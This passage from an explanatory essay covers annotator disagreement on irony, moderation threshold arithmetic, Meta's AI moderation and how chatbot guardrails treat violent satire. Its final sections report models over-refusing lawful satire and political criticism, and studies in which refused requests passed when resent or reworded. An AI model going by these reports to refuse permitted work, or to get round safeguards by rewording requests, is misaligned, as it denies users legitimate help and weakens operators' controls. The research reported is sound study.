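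Frenda and colleagues then measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority. Kappa averaged 0.41 for annotators from India and 0.50 for those from Ireland, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It averaged 0.41 for annotators who identified as Asian and 0.49 for those who identified as White, a difference that was significant. These are probably the same finding, since 15 annotators were from India and only 18 identified as Asian. Men and women had nearly the same average, although the men varied more.

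To study age, the researchers trained a separate classifier on each generation's labels and ran all of them on the same test exchanges. The classifiers for baby boomers and Generation Y agreed 71 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the men's and women's classifiers and 88 to 97 percent for classifiers from different countries. But only three annotators were boomers, and their classifier was trained on 441 exchanges while Generation Y's was trained on nearly 2,000, so the gap may have little to do with age.

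Lower agreement with the majority could mean that a group sees irony differently, or that some of its members were less careful. EPIC's quality control can't rule out carelessness. About 1 question in 100 was an attention check that told the annotator which button to press, and annotators had to get half of their checks right. Someone labelling 200 exchanges would typically see two checks, and a person clicking at random would pass at least one of them 75% of the time. Frenda and colleagues acknowledge that undetected noise may remain.

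MultiPICo extends the approach to nine languages, with 18,778 exchanges and 506 annotators. It records details such as age, gender, nationality and ethnicity, but these have been of limited use for predicting an annotator's labels, as people who share them can have very different senses of humour. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports that, on the Italian exchanges, only one of several language models, Minerva-7B, did better when given each annotator's age and gender.

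### From a majority vote to a predicted spread

The oldest way to handle disagreement is the majority vote. It is simple and removes many careless errors, but it treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene refined it by estimating each annotator's error rates and giving more weight to the reliable ones. Their method assumes that every item has one true label and that any other label is a mistake, so it could easily rate the only annotator who understands a forum's coded language as unreliable.

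A **soft label** records the share of annotators who chose each answer. For the swimming post that is 0.4 sincere and 0.6 harmless. Developers often train a classifier on soft labels by minimizing the cross-entropy

L = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

where the sum runs over the possible labels c, p(c) is the share of annotators who chose c, and q(c) is the probability that the classifier gives it. The table shows the loss for two possible predictions about the swimming post, using natural logarithms.

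| Predicted chance of "sincere" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 0.05 |

A classifier that is nearly certain the post is harmless has a low loss against the majority label but a higher loss against the soft label. Even a classifier that predicts the annotators' split perfectly has a loss of 0.67 in this example, while a perfect prediction for a unanimous post has a loss of zero. This makes cross-entropy awkward for comparing systems, though it works for training them.

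Soft labels come from small samples. With five annotators, a share of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.22, so another five might well have split one to four. Soft labels also omit the annotators' identities, so the person who knew the code and the person who pressed the wrong button each contribute 0.2.

A model of individual annotators predicts each person's label separately. In one design, a shared network turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small separate predictor for each annotator turns those numbers into a label. In another, the system also learns a list of numbers for each annotator and combines it with the text's, which works better when there are thousands of annotators with few labels each. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) tests such a model on EPIC. Xu and Jurgens also describe a 2022 system that predicts individual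 votes and lets its user choose which annotators make up the jury. A platform could use it to predict how twelve strangers would label the swimming post, and then how twelve people who know the forum would label it.

Instead of training a model, developers can now ask an existing language model to guess the spread of annotators' ratings. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, gave Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, a situation and a reply and asked it to guess how people's ratings were distributed from 1 to 6. Telling it to think about the annotators' different perspectives helped slightly.

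### The LeWiDi-2025 results

LeWiDi ("learning with disagreements") is a series of competitions for such methods. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, which used Jang and Frassinelli's replies to Steve for sarcasm, MultiPICo for irony, and two datasets on other subjects. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the soft label, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with distance measures, under which a perfect prediction always scores zero.

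The table converts some of their results into plainer units. For irony, it gives first the error in the predicted share of annotators saying "ironic", in percentage points, and then the percentage of individual labels that the system got wrong. For sarcasm, it gives the error in points on the six-point scale. Lower is better throughout.

| System | Irony, predicted share | Irony, individual labels | Sarcasm, predicted spread | Sarcasm, individual ratings |
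|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL (overall winner) | 21 | 29% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Ruiz and colleagues | 23 | 41% | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Always the most frequent answer | 26 | 32% | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Random guessing | 34 | 50% | 1.54 | 1.76 |

The winning team's system clearly learned something about individual annotators for sarcasm. For irony, it was only three percentage points better than always giving the most frequent answer, and no other team beat that baseline by a statistically significant margin. Leonardelli and colleagues think the large number of annotators may explain the weak results for irony.

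Opt-ICL used a language model trained on more than 40 other datasets in which annotators disagreed, and then on each dataset in the competition. To predict a person's label, it included as many of that person's earlier labels in the prompt as would fit. Those labels greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details added almost nothing. Nationality and ethnicity did help a smaller model from another team, perhaps because it had no better way to tell the annotators apart.

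Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't show that any system can predict how someone absent from its training data will read a post, which is what a platform would usually need.

Ruiz and colleagues also tried **best-of-N sampling**. The model answers the same question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time. A second model grades each step as great, okay or bad, and the method keeps the answer with the best average grade. This raised the rate of correct answers by 14 and 18 percent on two sets of mathematics problems. It did not help with sarcasm, where the average error was 1.01, compared with 1.00 for a single answer. Averaging the ten predicted spreads reduced the error to 0.91. Results for irony were similar, with errors of 26 points for a single answer, 26 for best-of-N and 24 for the average.

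The ten answers often included good ones. When the researchers picked the answer closest to the human ratings, the error for sarcasm fell to 0.51. They suspect that developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code, and they noticed that the reasoning about annotators was vaguer and much shorter, which left the judge with less to grade. They see no reason in principle why the method shouldn't work. But choosing with hindsight exaggerates what any judge could achieve. Only a handful of people rated each reply, so some of the spread in their ratings is due to chance, which no reasoning can predict. A judge would also struggle to find a faulty step in an argument that 30 percent of people will see sarcasm when the true figure is 50 percent. Averaging doesn't require finding one, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

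The ten answers also differed more from one another on the items where the model did worse, so a filter could send a post to a human reviewer when the model's repeated answers about it differ.

### Should the disagreement be kept?

*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), which describes the previous LeWiDi competition, argues for keeping disagreement and calls training on aggregated labels "obviously inappropriate" for subjective tasks. Its main argument is that a majority vote erases minority views, and does so systematically if, as EPIC suggests, some groups agree with the majority less than others do. It also objects to the older practice of dropping items that annotators found hard. In a dataset about violent satire, those items would include most of the texts worth studying.

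A filter must eventually block a post or let it through, however subtle its training data were. Some people defend majority votes on this ground, but a filter can make that decision without them. It can predict that 40 percent of readers would take a post as sincere, and its operators can set the cut-off for blocking at 30 percent, or at 60, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A majority vote fixes the cut-off at 50 percent before anyone has considered those harms.

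The stronger argument is that some labels are wrong. Oprea and Magdy concluded that "third-party annotation for sarcasm should not be trusted", because readers have to guess whether a tweet was sarcastic, while its author usually knows. If a man posts a sincere call for a massacre and four of five annotators take it for a joke, the post gets a soft label of 0.2 for sincerity even though he meant it.

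Much of the dispute goes away once people say what the label is for. If the question is how readers will take a post, the spread of annotators' labels is the answer, and discarding it loses information. If the question is what the author meant, readers' labels are only evidence, and outside facts can show that all of them are wrong. For the woman at the railway station, an even split among careful annotators may be the most accurate label available.

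In either case it makes sense to store each annotator's labels separately, because a developer who keeps only the majority label can't recover the individual votes later.

### Telling noise from perspective

Someone still has to decide which of the stored labels to believe, and several kinds of evidence would help.

The most direct way to separate noise from differences in perspective is to ask the same people again a few weeks later. If annotators all had the same views but answered inconsistently, two of them would disagree with each other exactly as often as one of them disagrees with his or her own earlier answers. So if people contradict themselves on 25 percent of posts and one another on 27 percent, differences in perspective account for very little of the disagreement. If they contradict one another on 45 percent, those differences account for a lot of it. People may remember their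 first answers, which would make this test underestimate the noise.

Researchers can also ask annotators to explain their labels. For VariErr, another dataset in LeWiDi-2025, four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained every label. They then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. An annotator who rejects his or her own label then probably made a mistake the first time. A label that its author defends and others accept as reasonable is more likely to be a real alternative reading. VariErr is about whether one sentence follows from another, but the method would work for jokes.

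Researchers can test whether missing knowledge is the cause by supplying it. They can tell the three annotators who saw only a swimming trip what the forum means by "go swimming" and show them ten earlier posts. If the three change their answers, they lacked information. If they still say "harmless" while the fourth annotator says "sincere", the difference probably lies in their thresholds or values.

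Patterns across many posts also help show why annotators disagree. Disagreement that runs in one direction, as among the Yoruba speakers, suggests that annotators apply different thresholds. If annotators from one country agree with one another much better than with everybody else, they probably share a perspective, since careless annotators don't agree especially well with anyone. That comparison would help explain EPIC's lower kappas for Indian annotators. If a model can predict from an annotator's earlier labels when they will depart from the majority, as Opt-ICL could to some extent for sarcasm, those departures can't be purely random.

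These methods can identify a consistent perspective, but annotators who hold it can still misjudge an author. An annotator who takes every joke about death as a threat will pass the retest and defend each label sincerely. Only evidence about the authors would show how often that annotator is right.

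## What each kind of mistake costs

A platform usually has to act on a post before it knows what the author meant, so some of its decisions will be wrong. How cautious it should be depends on whom each kind of mistake hurts and how badly.

| Mistake | Who bears the cost | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Satirists and artists | The work, its audience and sometimes the account |
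| False positive | People who quote a call for violence to condemn it | Their reply, while the original may stay up |
| False positive | People wrongly reported to the police | Privacy, a job or their liberty |
| False negative | Possible victims | Their lives |
| False negative | The group that the post attacks | Safety, and the confidence to speak in public |
| False negative | Readers drawn in by the post | Their freedom, if they act on it |

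### Wrongful removals and reports

The evidence about satire is mostly single cases, such as the "Two Buttons" comment, because nobody seems to have counted how often platforms remove satire by mistake. These mistakes would be hard to count, since a satirist whose post is removed may never appeal, and the company's records will then show a correct removal.

People who document violence run a similar risk. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression*, keyword filters and hash-matching tools routinely remove evidence of abuses. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and copies of the file have the same hash. Once a platform has stored the hash of an execution video, it can block every copy, whether it comes from the killers or a war crimes investigator. In a two-part analysis of automated moderation from July 2026, the American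 digital rights group EFF cites Human Rights Watch's 2020 warning that there is "no way of knowing" how much evidence of serious crimes has been lost this way.

According to EFF, documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta showed that its terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This is probably the share of deletions that were wrong (a precision of 23 percent), because deleting 77 percent of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have left few on the platform. Meta's systems also missed a lot of hate speech, so Arabic speakers may have suffered from both kinds of mistake. The figure is too old to describe current systems, but EFF reports that researchers in the region still find moderation overzealous.

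A wrongful police report can harm someone far more than removing their content. A June 2025 panel, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks*, discussed a man whom police wrongly detained after Facebook mistranslated his post. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot Claude about violent ideas. The charge is unproven and the referral may turn out to have been right, but if it was wrong, an acquittal won't undo most of the damage.

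These are anecdotes, and the companies have published little that would show how typical they are. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. An outsider would need to know how many of those referrals led police to a real threat to calculate their precision.

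### Missed threats

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers examined and banned it. They did not refer it because they found no "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral. O'Leary doesn't suggest that anyone thought the user was joking. The reviewers recognised a violation but misjudged how dangerous the user was.

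OpenAI had already begun to loosen its criteria for referrals before the shooting, and they no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today. She did not claim that a referral would have prevented the shooting, and nobody can know whether it would have. The ban evidently didn't keep the user off ChatGPT, because OpenAI later discovered her second account.

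Even a successful referral leaves some doubt about what it prevented. A Korean news report, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described where he would wait for her and claimed to have bought several guns. OpenAI told the FBI, local police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he had never owned a gun. The referral may have saved a life, but it is also possible that he would only have frightened someone.

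Missed posts can also do harm without leading to an attack. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, captioned "- 6 million" with a juice box emoji, which is a code because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Jewish viewers who understand the code see somebody celebrating the Holocaust, and that hurts them whatever other viewers do next. CyberWell campaigns against online antisemitism and chose the video to illustrate the problem, so this example doesn't show how often platforms miss such videos.

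*Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a paper by APC, an international network of digital rights groups, cites a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It found that derogatory terms for gay men and transgender people became 58 and 62 percent more common on X under Elon Musk. Musk had cut the company's safety staff, but he had also let suspended users return, so the count can't separate the effects of the two. APC also asserts that moderation failures at Meta have let online abuse turn into offline persecution. That is plausible, but a rise in slurs doesn't prove it. Testing it directly would mean leaving up a random half of the calls for violence and counting the attacks, which no platform could ethically do.

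The evidence about readers drawn in by extreme material is even weaker. After an attack such as the Palm Springs bombing, investigators look through what the attacker read and often find such material. To estimate its effect, they would also need to know how many people read it and did nothing, and how many attackers would have found another reason to attack.

### A filter at work on 100,000 posts

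Suppose a filter examines 100,000 posts worded as endorsements of mass harm, and 1 percent of them are sincere. The filter catches 90 percent of the sincere posts and also flags 10 percent of the others, which is its **false-positive rate**.

| | Flagged | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not sincere | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,800 flagged posts are sincere, a precision of 8.3 percent, so the filter wrongly flags eleven posts for every sincere one it catches. Its developers could still truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy, but a filter that flagged nothing would be 99 percent accurate.

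Precision is low because harmless posts are so common that the tenth the filter wrongly flags far outnumber the sincere ones. If 20 percent of the posts were sincere, the same filter would have a precision of 69 percent. With one sincere post in a thousand, precision would be below 1 percent. To reach 50 percent precision at the original base rate while still catching as many sincere posts, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 10 percent to 0.9 percent.

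A filter with such low precision may still be worth running. If a wrongful removal does 1 unit of harm and a missed sincere post does 20, removing everything the filter flags results in 11,900 units of harm, with 9,900 from wrongful removals and 2,000 from missed posts. Leaving everything up results in 20,000. If a missed post does only 5 units of harm, the totals are 10,400 with the filter and 5,000 without it. The totals are equal when a missed post does 11 times as much harm as a wrongful removal.

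### Where to set the threshold

The same reasoning applies to a single post. Let p be the probability that its author is sincere, C<sub>FP</sub> the cost of a false positive and C<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative. If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub>. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × C<sub>FN</sub>. Removal is cheaper when

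(1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub> < p × C<sub>FN</sub>

and rearranging this gives the rule to flag the post when

p > C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

If missing a harmful post does 20 times as much harm as wrongly removing a harmless one, the threshold for removal is a 1/21 chance that the post is harmful, or about 4.8 percent. A platform that accepts this ratio should remove a post that is 95 percent likely to be harmless. If a wrongful removal counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1.00 from leaving that post up and 0.95 from removing it.

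Nobody has measured the ratio of 20. It depends on a factual question, how much harm sincere posts cause, and a moral one, how much losing a joke matters compared with that harm. Someone who doubts that posts lead to violence might choose a ratio of 5, which gives a threshold of 17 percent. With a ratio of 100, the threshold is 1 percent, and almost any deadpan satire about mass death would have to be removed.

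The formula also assumes that correct decisions have no downside and that removing a sincere post prevents all its harm. If the author can repost it elsewhere within the hour, removal might prevent only half the harm. The relevant ratio is then 10, and the threshold rises to 9 percent.

Appeals, by contrast, lower the threshold for removal. If a platform restores wrongly removed posts quickly enough that a wrongful removal does only a quarter as much harm, the threshold falls from 4.8 percent to 1.2 percent. A platform can therefore remove more posts when its appeals work well, and should remove fewer if they stop working.

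### Asking a person to look

Platforms can also send a post to a human reviewer. Suppose reviewers are always right and a review costs 0.2, a fifth as much as a wrongful removal. The table compares the expected costs.

| Chance that the post is sincere | Leave up | Remove | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 18.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

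If p is the probability that a post is sincere advocacy, the expected loss is 20p for leaving it up, 1 − p for removing it, and 0.2 for reviewing it. To minimize that loss, the platform should leave the post up when p is below 1 percent, remove it automatically when p is above 80 percent, and review it otherwise.

If the platform knows only whether the filter flagged a post, it should review all the flagged posts, which have an 8.3 percent chance of being sincere. Unflagged posts have about a 0.1 percent chance of being sincere and can stay up. The reviews cost 2,160 and the 100 misses still cost 2,000, for a total of 4,160, about a third of what automatic removal cost.

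The burden of reviewing content includes more than wages. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* notes that human review is hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. Automation spares some moderators, but EFF points out that the people hired to train the models have to look at similar material.

There may also be too few reviewers. At two minutes a post, reviewing the 10,800 flagged posts would take 360 hours. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to check. If reviewers can't read everything, the formula implies that they should concentrate on posts with a probability near 4.8 percent, where either automatic decision has a high expected harm. The platform can remove the highest-scoring posts without human review, even though they look the most alarming,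 unless somebody also needs to decide whether to call the police.

### When the probabilities or the reviewers are wrong

These thresholds work only if the classifier is **calibrated**, meaning that about 5 percent of the posts it scores at 5 percent are sincere, and likewise for every other score. A change in the base rate of sincere posts can be enough to ruin the calibration. Suppose developers trained the classifier on a collection in which half the posts were sincere, and it gives a new post a score of 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. On the platform, sincere posts are outnumbered 99 to 1, so if the posts otherwise resemble those in the collection, the real odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3 percent. A platform that trusted the score would automatically remove a post it should have sent to a reviewer.

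Small errors matter more at the low end of the scale. If a classifier scores a group of posts at 0.5 percent when 3 percent of them are sincere, the platform leaves them up at an expected cost of 0.60 per post, three times the cost of reviewing one.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge a share e of sincere posts and the same share of harmless ones, a review costs 0.2 + 20ep + e(1 − p), and the range in which it is worthwhile shrinks quickly:

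| Reviewers' error rate | Review when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% and 80% |
| 10% | 1.7% and 24% |
| 30% | 3.5% and 7.5% |
| 40% | Never worthwhile |

It is better to automatically remove a post with a 50 percent chance of being sincere than to send it to reviewers, even if they are right nine times out of ten. They would let through one in ten of the sincere posts, each counted as 20 units of harm, so automatic removal does less harm overall.

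Measured error rates for this task don't seem to be available. In Oprea and Magdy's study, readers took 30 percent of the sarcastic tweets literally and mistook 13 percent of the others for sarcasm. At those rates, review would be worthwhile between about 3 and 15 percent, though ordinary tweets are a poor guide to calls for massacre. Six of Meta's seven reviewers misread the abortion posts as death threats, which suggests that some violent satire is much harder to recognize.

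Reviewers who see only the words that misled the classifier are likely to be misled too, so they can do little for such posts. Giving them the thread and the author's history would make each review more expensive, but it might widen the range of posts worth reviewing.

### Why one threshold can't serve every action

A platform can label a post, show it to fewer people, remove it or ban its author. These actions do different amounts of damage when they are mistaken and different amounts of good when they are right, so each needs its own threshold. With some invented costs, again counting a wrongful removal as 1:

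| Action | Cost if the post is harmless | Harm prevented if it is sincere | Better than nothing when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 0.1 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Reduced reach | 0.3 | 10 | 2.9% |
| Removal | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Account ban | 15 | 25 | 38% |

In this example, a ban does 14 units more damage than removal when it is wrong and prevents only 5 more units of harm when it is right, so the platform should prefer a ban only when p is above 74 percent. The author's other posts could provide the evidence needed to be that confident.

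Reducing a satirical post's reach by mistake can do more harm than it seems to if the author doesn't find out. A satirist who learns that a post was removed can appeal. If the platform shows the post to fewer people without saying so, the satirist may conclude that the joke wasn't funny and not know there is anything to appeal.

Whether to refer someone to the police depends on how likely they are to be planning an attack. Les Knight sincerely wants humanity to die out, but he has no plan to hurt anybody, so his sincerity is no reason to call the police. Suppose that one in 900 sincere advocates is preparing an attack. If the platform reported everyone who wrote one of the 900 sincere posts that the filter caught, police would have to investigate 899 people who weren't planning an attack to find the one who was. If it also reported everyone who wrote one of the 9,900 wrongly flagged posts,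 the 899 would rise to 10,799. People could die if the platform misses an attack, so even a small chance of one may justify a referral, but the platform needs evidence of a plan as well as of a belief.

OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals, in effect lowering its threshold, and after Tumbler Ridge it promised to keep strengthening them. The harm from a missed threat is obvious when eight people die, but the harm to people referred by mistake is harder to see. A company that responds only to visible failures could therefore keep lowering its threshold without learning how much harm that does. An accurate count of mistaken referrals would guard against this.

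### Meta's move to AI moderation

These calculations matter more as platforms automate more of their decisions. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. People would continue to play "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against account bans and reports to the police. Keeping people involved in those decisions fits the reasoning above, because mistakes there do the most harm.

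In Meta's early tests, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta also said the systems could adapt to regional slang, code words and emoji meanings, which might help with a case like the juice box video. But it gave no results for violent speech or satire. A scam usually has to ask for money or a password, so a system that is good at spotting scams can still fail to recognise a deadpan joke.

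The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the plan with reservations. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues thought it could reduce the wrongful removals the Board had complained about for years, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

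Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC reports that some of those jobs were in the teams responsible for safety. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), relying on the Financial Times, described a plan to raise that share above 90 percent for certain formats by the end of the year.

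In its July analysis, EFF accepted that automated moderation is permanent and asked how companies should use it. It recommended regular audits for bias and a right to have a person decide each appeal, among other measures. It also wanted automated systems to assist moderators rather than replace them, for example by choosing which posts they see first. This is close to the review option above, but having people decide appeals on Meta's scale would be expensive. At two minutes each, the appeals Meta received in February 2024 would have occupied about 1,500 full-time reviewers for the month.

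On 1 October the Oversight Board began research on how companies should moderate with language models. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on topics including how the models compare with existing systems, when they should pass a post to a person, and how outsiders could audit them. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so its report may contain better evidence than any published so far.

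*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report of 25 November in which Meta employees called the change "a mess". They said the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and wrongly took down posts. Some teams had lost a third or half of their staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. These are the views of a few insiders at a company that had just cut thousands of jobs, and they include no error rates. But employees who deal with complaints are well placed to notice when appeals stop working.

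Meta denied that its moderation was failing and said that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average while finding 10 percent more violations. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals and both figures applied to the 100,000 posts in the example, the filter would catch 990 sincere posts instead of 900 and wrongly flag about 8,600 instead of 9,900. With automatic removal, the weighted error total would fall by about a quarter, from 11,900 to 8,800. Satirists and possible victims would both be better off, although nine out of ten removals would still be wrong.

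But Meta's figures are averages, presumably across everything from spam to terrorism, and satire about mass death must be a tiny part of that. Suppose it accounts for one decision in a thousand. If its error rate doubled from 20 to 40 percent, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, and Meta could still report fewer mistakes overall. Outsiders could tell whether satirists are better off only if Meta published separate error rates for satire and for sincere threats, along with the share of wrongly removed posts that it restores and how long that takes.

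## How chatbots and their safety filters treat violent satire

A chatbot has to judge a request before the text exists, whereas a moderator judges a finished text. Whether the result works as satire also depends partly on how well the chatbot writes it. For example, a comic writer might ask for a memo in which an oil executive proposes human extinction to meet an emissions target, and say it is for a satirical magazine.

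### Three places where the request can fail

Many companies run their chatbots with a **guardrail model**, a separate classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of the language model. When it checks input, it receives the writer's message, often with the earlier conversation. This input includes the claim about the magazine, but the memo hasn't been written yet, so the guardrail model has to classify the request from a one-sentence summary of the joke.

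If the message passes, the language model may still refuse. It receives the same conversation as the classifier, plus any instructions from the company that built the product. A company that runs a writing tool for comedians could say so in those instructions, which would be better evidence of a satirical purpose than a remark from an anonymous user. Unlike a classifier, the model can also change the memo, for example by making the executive more ridiculous or replacing extinction with a very long holiday.

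A guardrail model can check the finished memo before it reaches the user. Whether it also receives the writer's explanation depends on the design. The guardrail model described in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) receives the conversation along with the reply. A model that receives only the memo lacks that context, as does a person who finds a screenshot of it.

One version of Qwen3Guard checks a reply while the chatbot is still writing it, so the operator can cut off harmful text early. This could cause problems for satire, because the clearest sign that a piece is satirical may come late, as it does in *A Modest Proposal*.

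Using several stages makes it harder for a sincere advocate to get help, but it also blocks more satire. If each of the three stages let through 30 percent of sincere requests, and their mistakes were independent, fewer than 3 percent would pass all three. If each wrongly stopped 5 percent of satirical requests, about 14 percent would be stopped by at least one stage. In practice the stages' mistakes probably overlap, which would make both effects smaller.

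The writer's best response depends on which stage blocked the memo. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026), a study of how models respond after refusing something, counted blocks by the companies' classifiers separately because no later message can undo them. A model's own refusal is less final. Jordan took requests that each of six models had refused once and sent them four more times, unchanged. Depending on the model, 9 to 144 of those requests got a mixture of answers and refusals.

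A writer may not learn much from a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72 percent of the 144 unexplained refusals from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were identical apologies. Newer models give more varied refusals and more reasons.

### What OpenAI's rules imply about satire

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October version (OpenAI, 2025) forbids a model to create content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". For example, it disallows a pamphlet to persuade young people to join Islamic State, "even with a disclaimer". It allows critical or factual discussion, such as in news reporting or education. Other rules allow extreme gore in artistic contexts and let a model depict hateful content for critical or educational purposes without endorsing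 it.

None of these rules mentions satire, although Meta's policy on hateful conduct does. A model has to infer how they apply to satire, and the word "endorses" is ambiguous. Swift's narrator endorses killing children, but Swift doesn't. If the rule covers the narrator's views, it forbids a lot of good satire, but if it covers the author's views, applying it requires knowing what the user means.

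The extinction memo is probably allowed either way, because an imaginary oil executive isn't an extremist movement and extinction need not involve violence. A satirical recruitment pamphlet for Islamic State would be harder to judge. If the only sign of satire were a note at the top, anyone could delete the note and use the pamphlet, so the remark about disclaimers seems right. But if the satire were in the text itself, such as a promise of free parking in paradise, the pamphlet would be no use to a recruiter even without the note.

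The document also lets models translate, summarise or correct material that the user supplies, even if they would not be allowed to write it from scratch, as long as they add no new disallowed content. A satirist who has already drafted something violent could therefore ask for help with the grammar. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk, because the user already has the text.

Jordan's results suggest that models in August 2026 made a similar distinction between usable material and discussion of the same topic. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, code or text to send, and rewrote them as requests for explanations. The models then answered 263 of them every time. This doesn't help the comic writer much, because the writer needs a memo rather than an explanation of corporate satire.

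### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The best evidence on how models respond to requests for violent satire comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), which examined whether models' answers reflect national laws against criticising governments. The Board chose five jurisdictions that enforce such laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have none or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each, it picked four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

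In March 2026, the Board sent seven kinds of request about each target to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and repeated each request five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address.

Two kinds of request involved violence. One asked for a reasoned argument that violence against the target was justified. The other asked for "a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing violence" against it. The models refused 94 percent of these requests for the permissive jurisdictions and 92 percent for the restrictive ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The two figures may be the wrong way round, because the Board's own regression shows slightly more refusals for the restrictive jurisdictions.)

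The models were much more willing to help with peaceful criticism. When the Board asked for a protest flyer or an ordinary satirical limerick, the models refused 14 percent of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34 percent of those about restrictive ones. Most commentary has been about this gap. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, says that free-speech advocates should take it seriously, but doesn't discuss the violent requests. Refusing those is easier to defend, although much violent satire about politicians is also lawful.

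Two models refused far fewer violent requests than the others:

| Model | Refused, both requests together | Wrote violent satire | Wrote a justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 73% | 35% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | about 10% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | over 97% each | under 6% each | under 6% each |

Gemini 3 Pro refused 96 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 91 percent. The Board does not give Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rate for satire, but it can be calculated. The model complied with 28 percent of the violent requests overall and 46 percent of those for justifications. Half of the violent requests were for satire, so it complied with about 10 percent of those. The limits for the six strictest models can be calculated in the same way.

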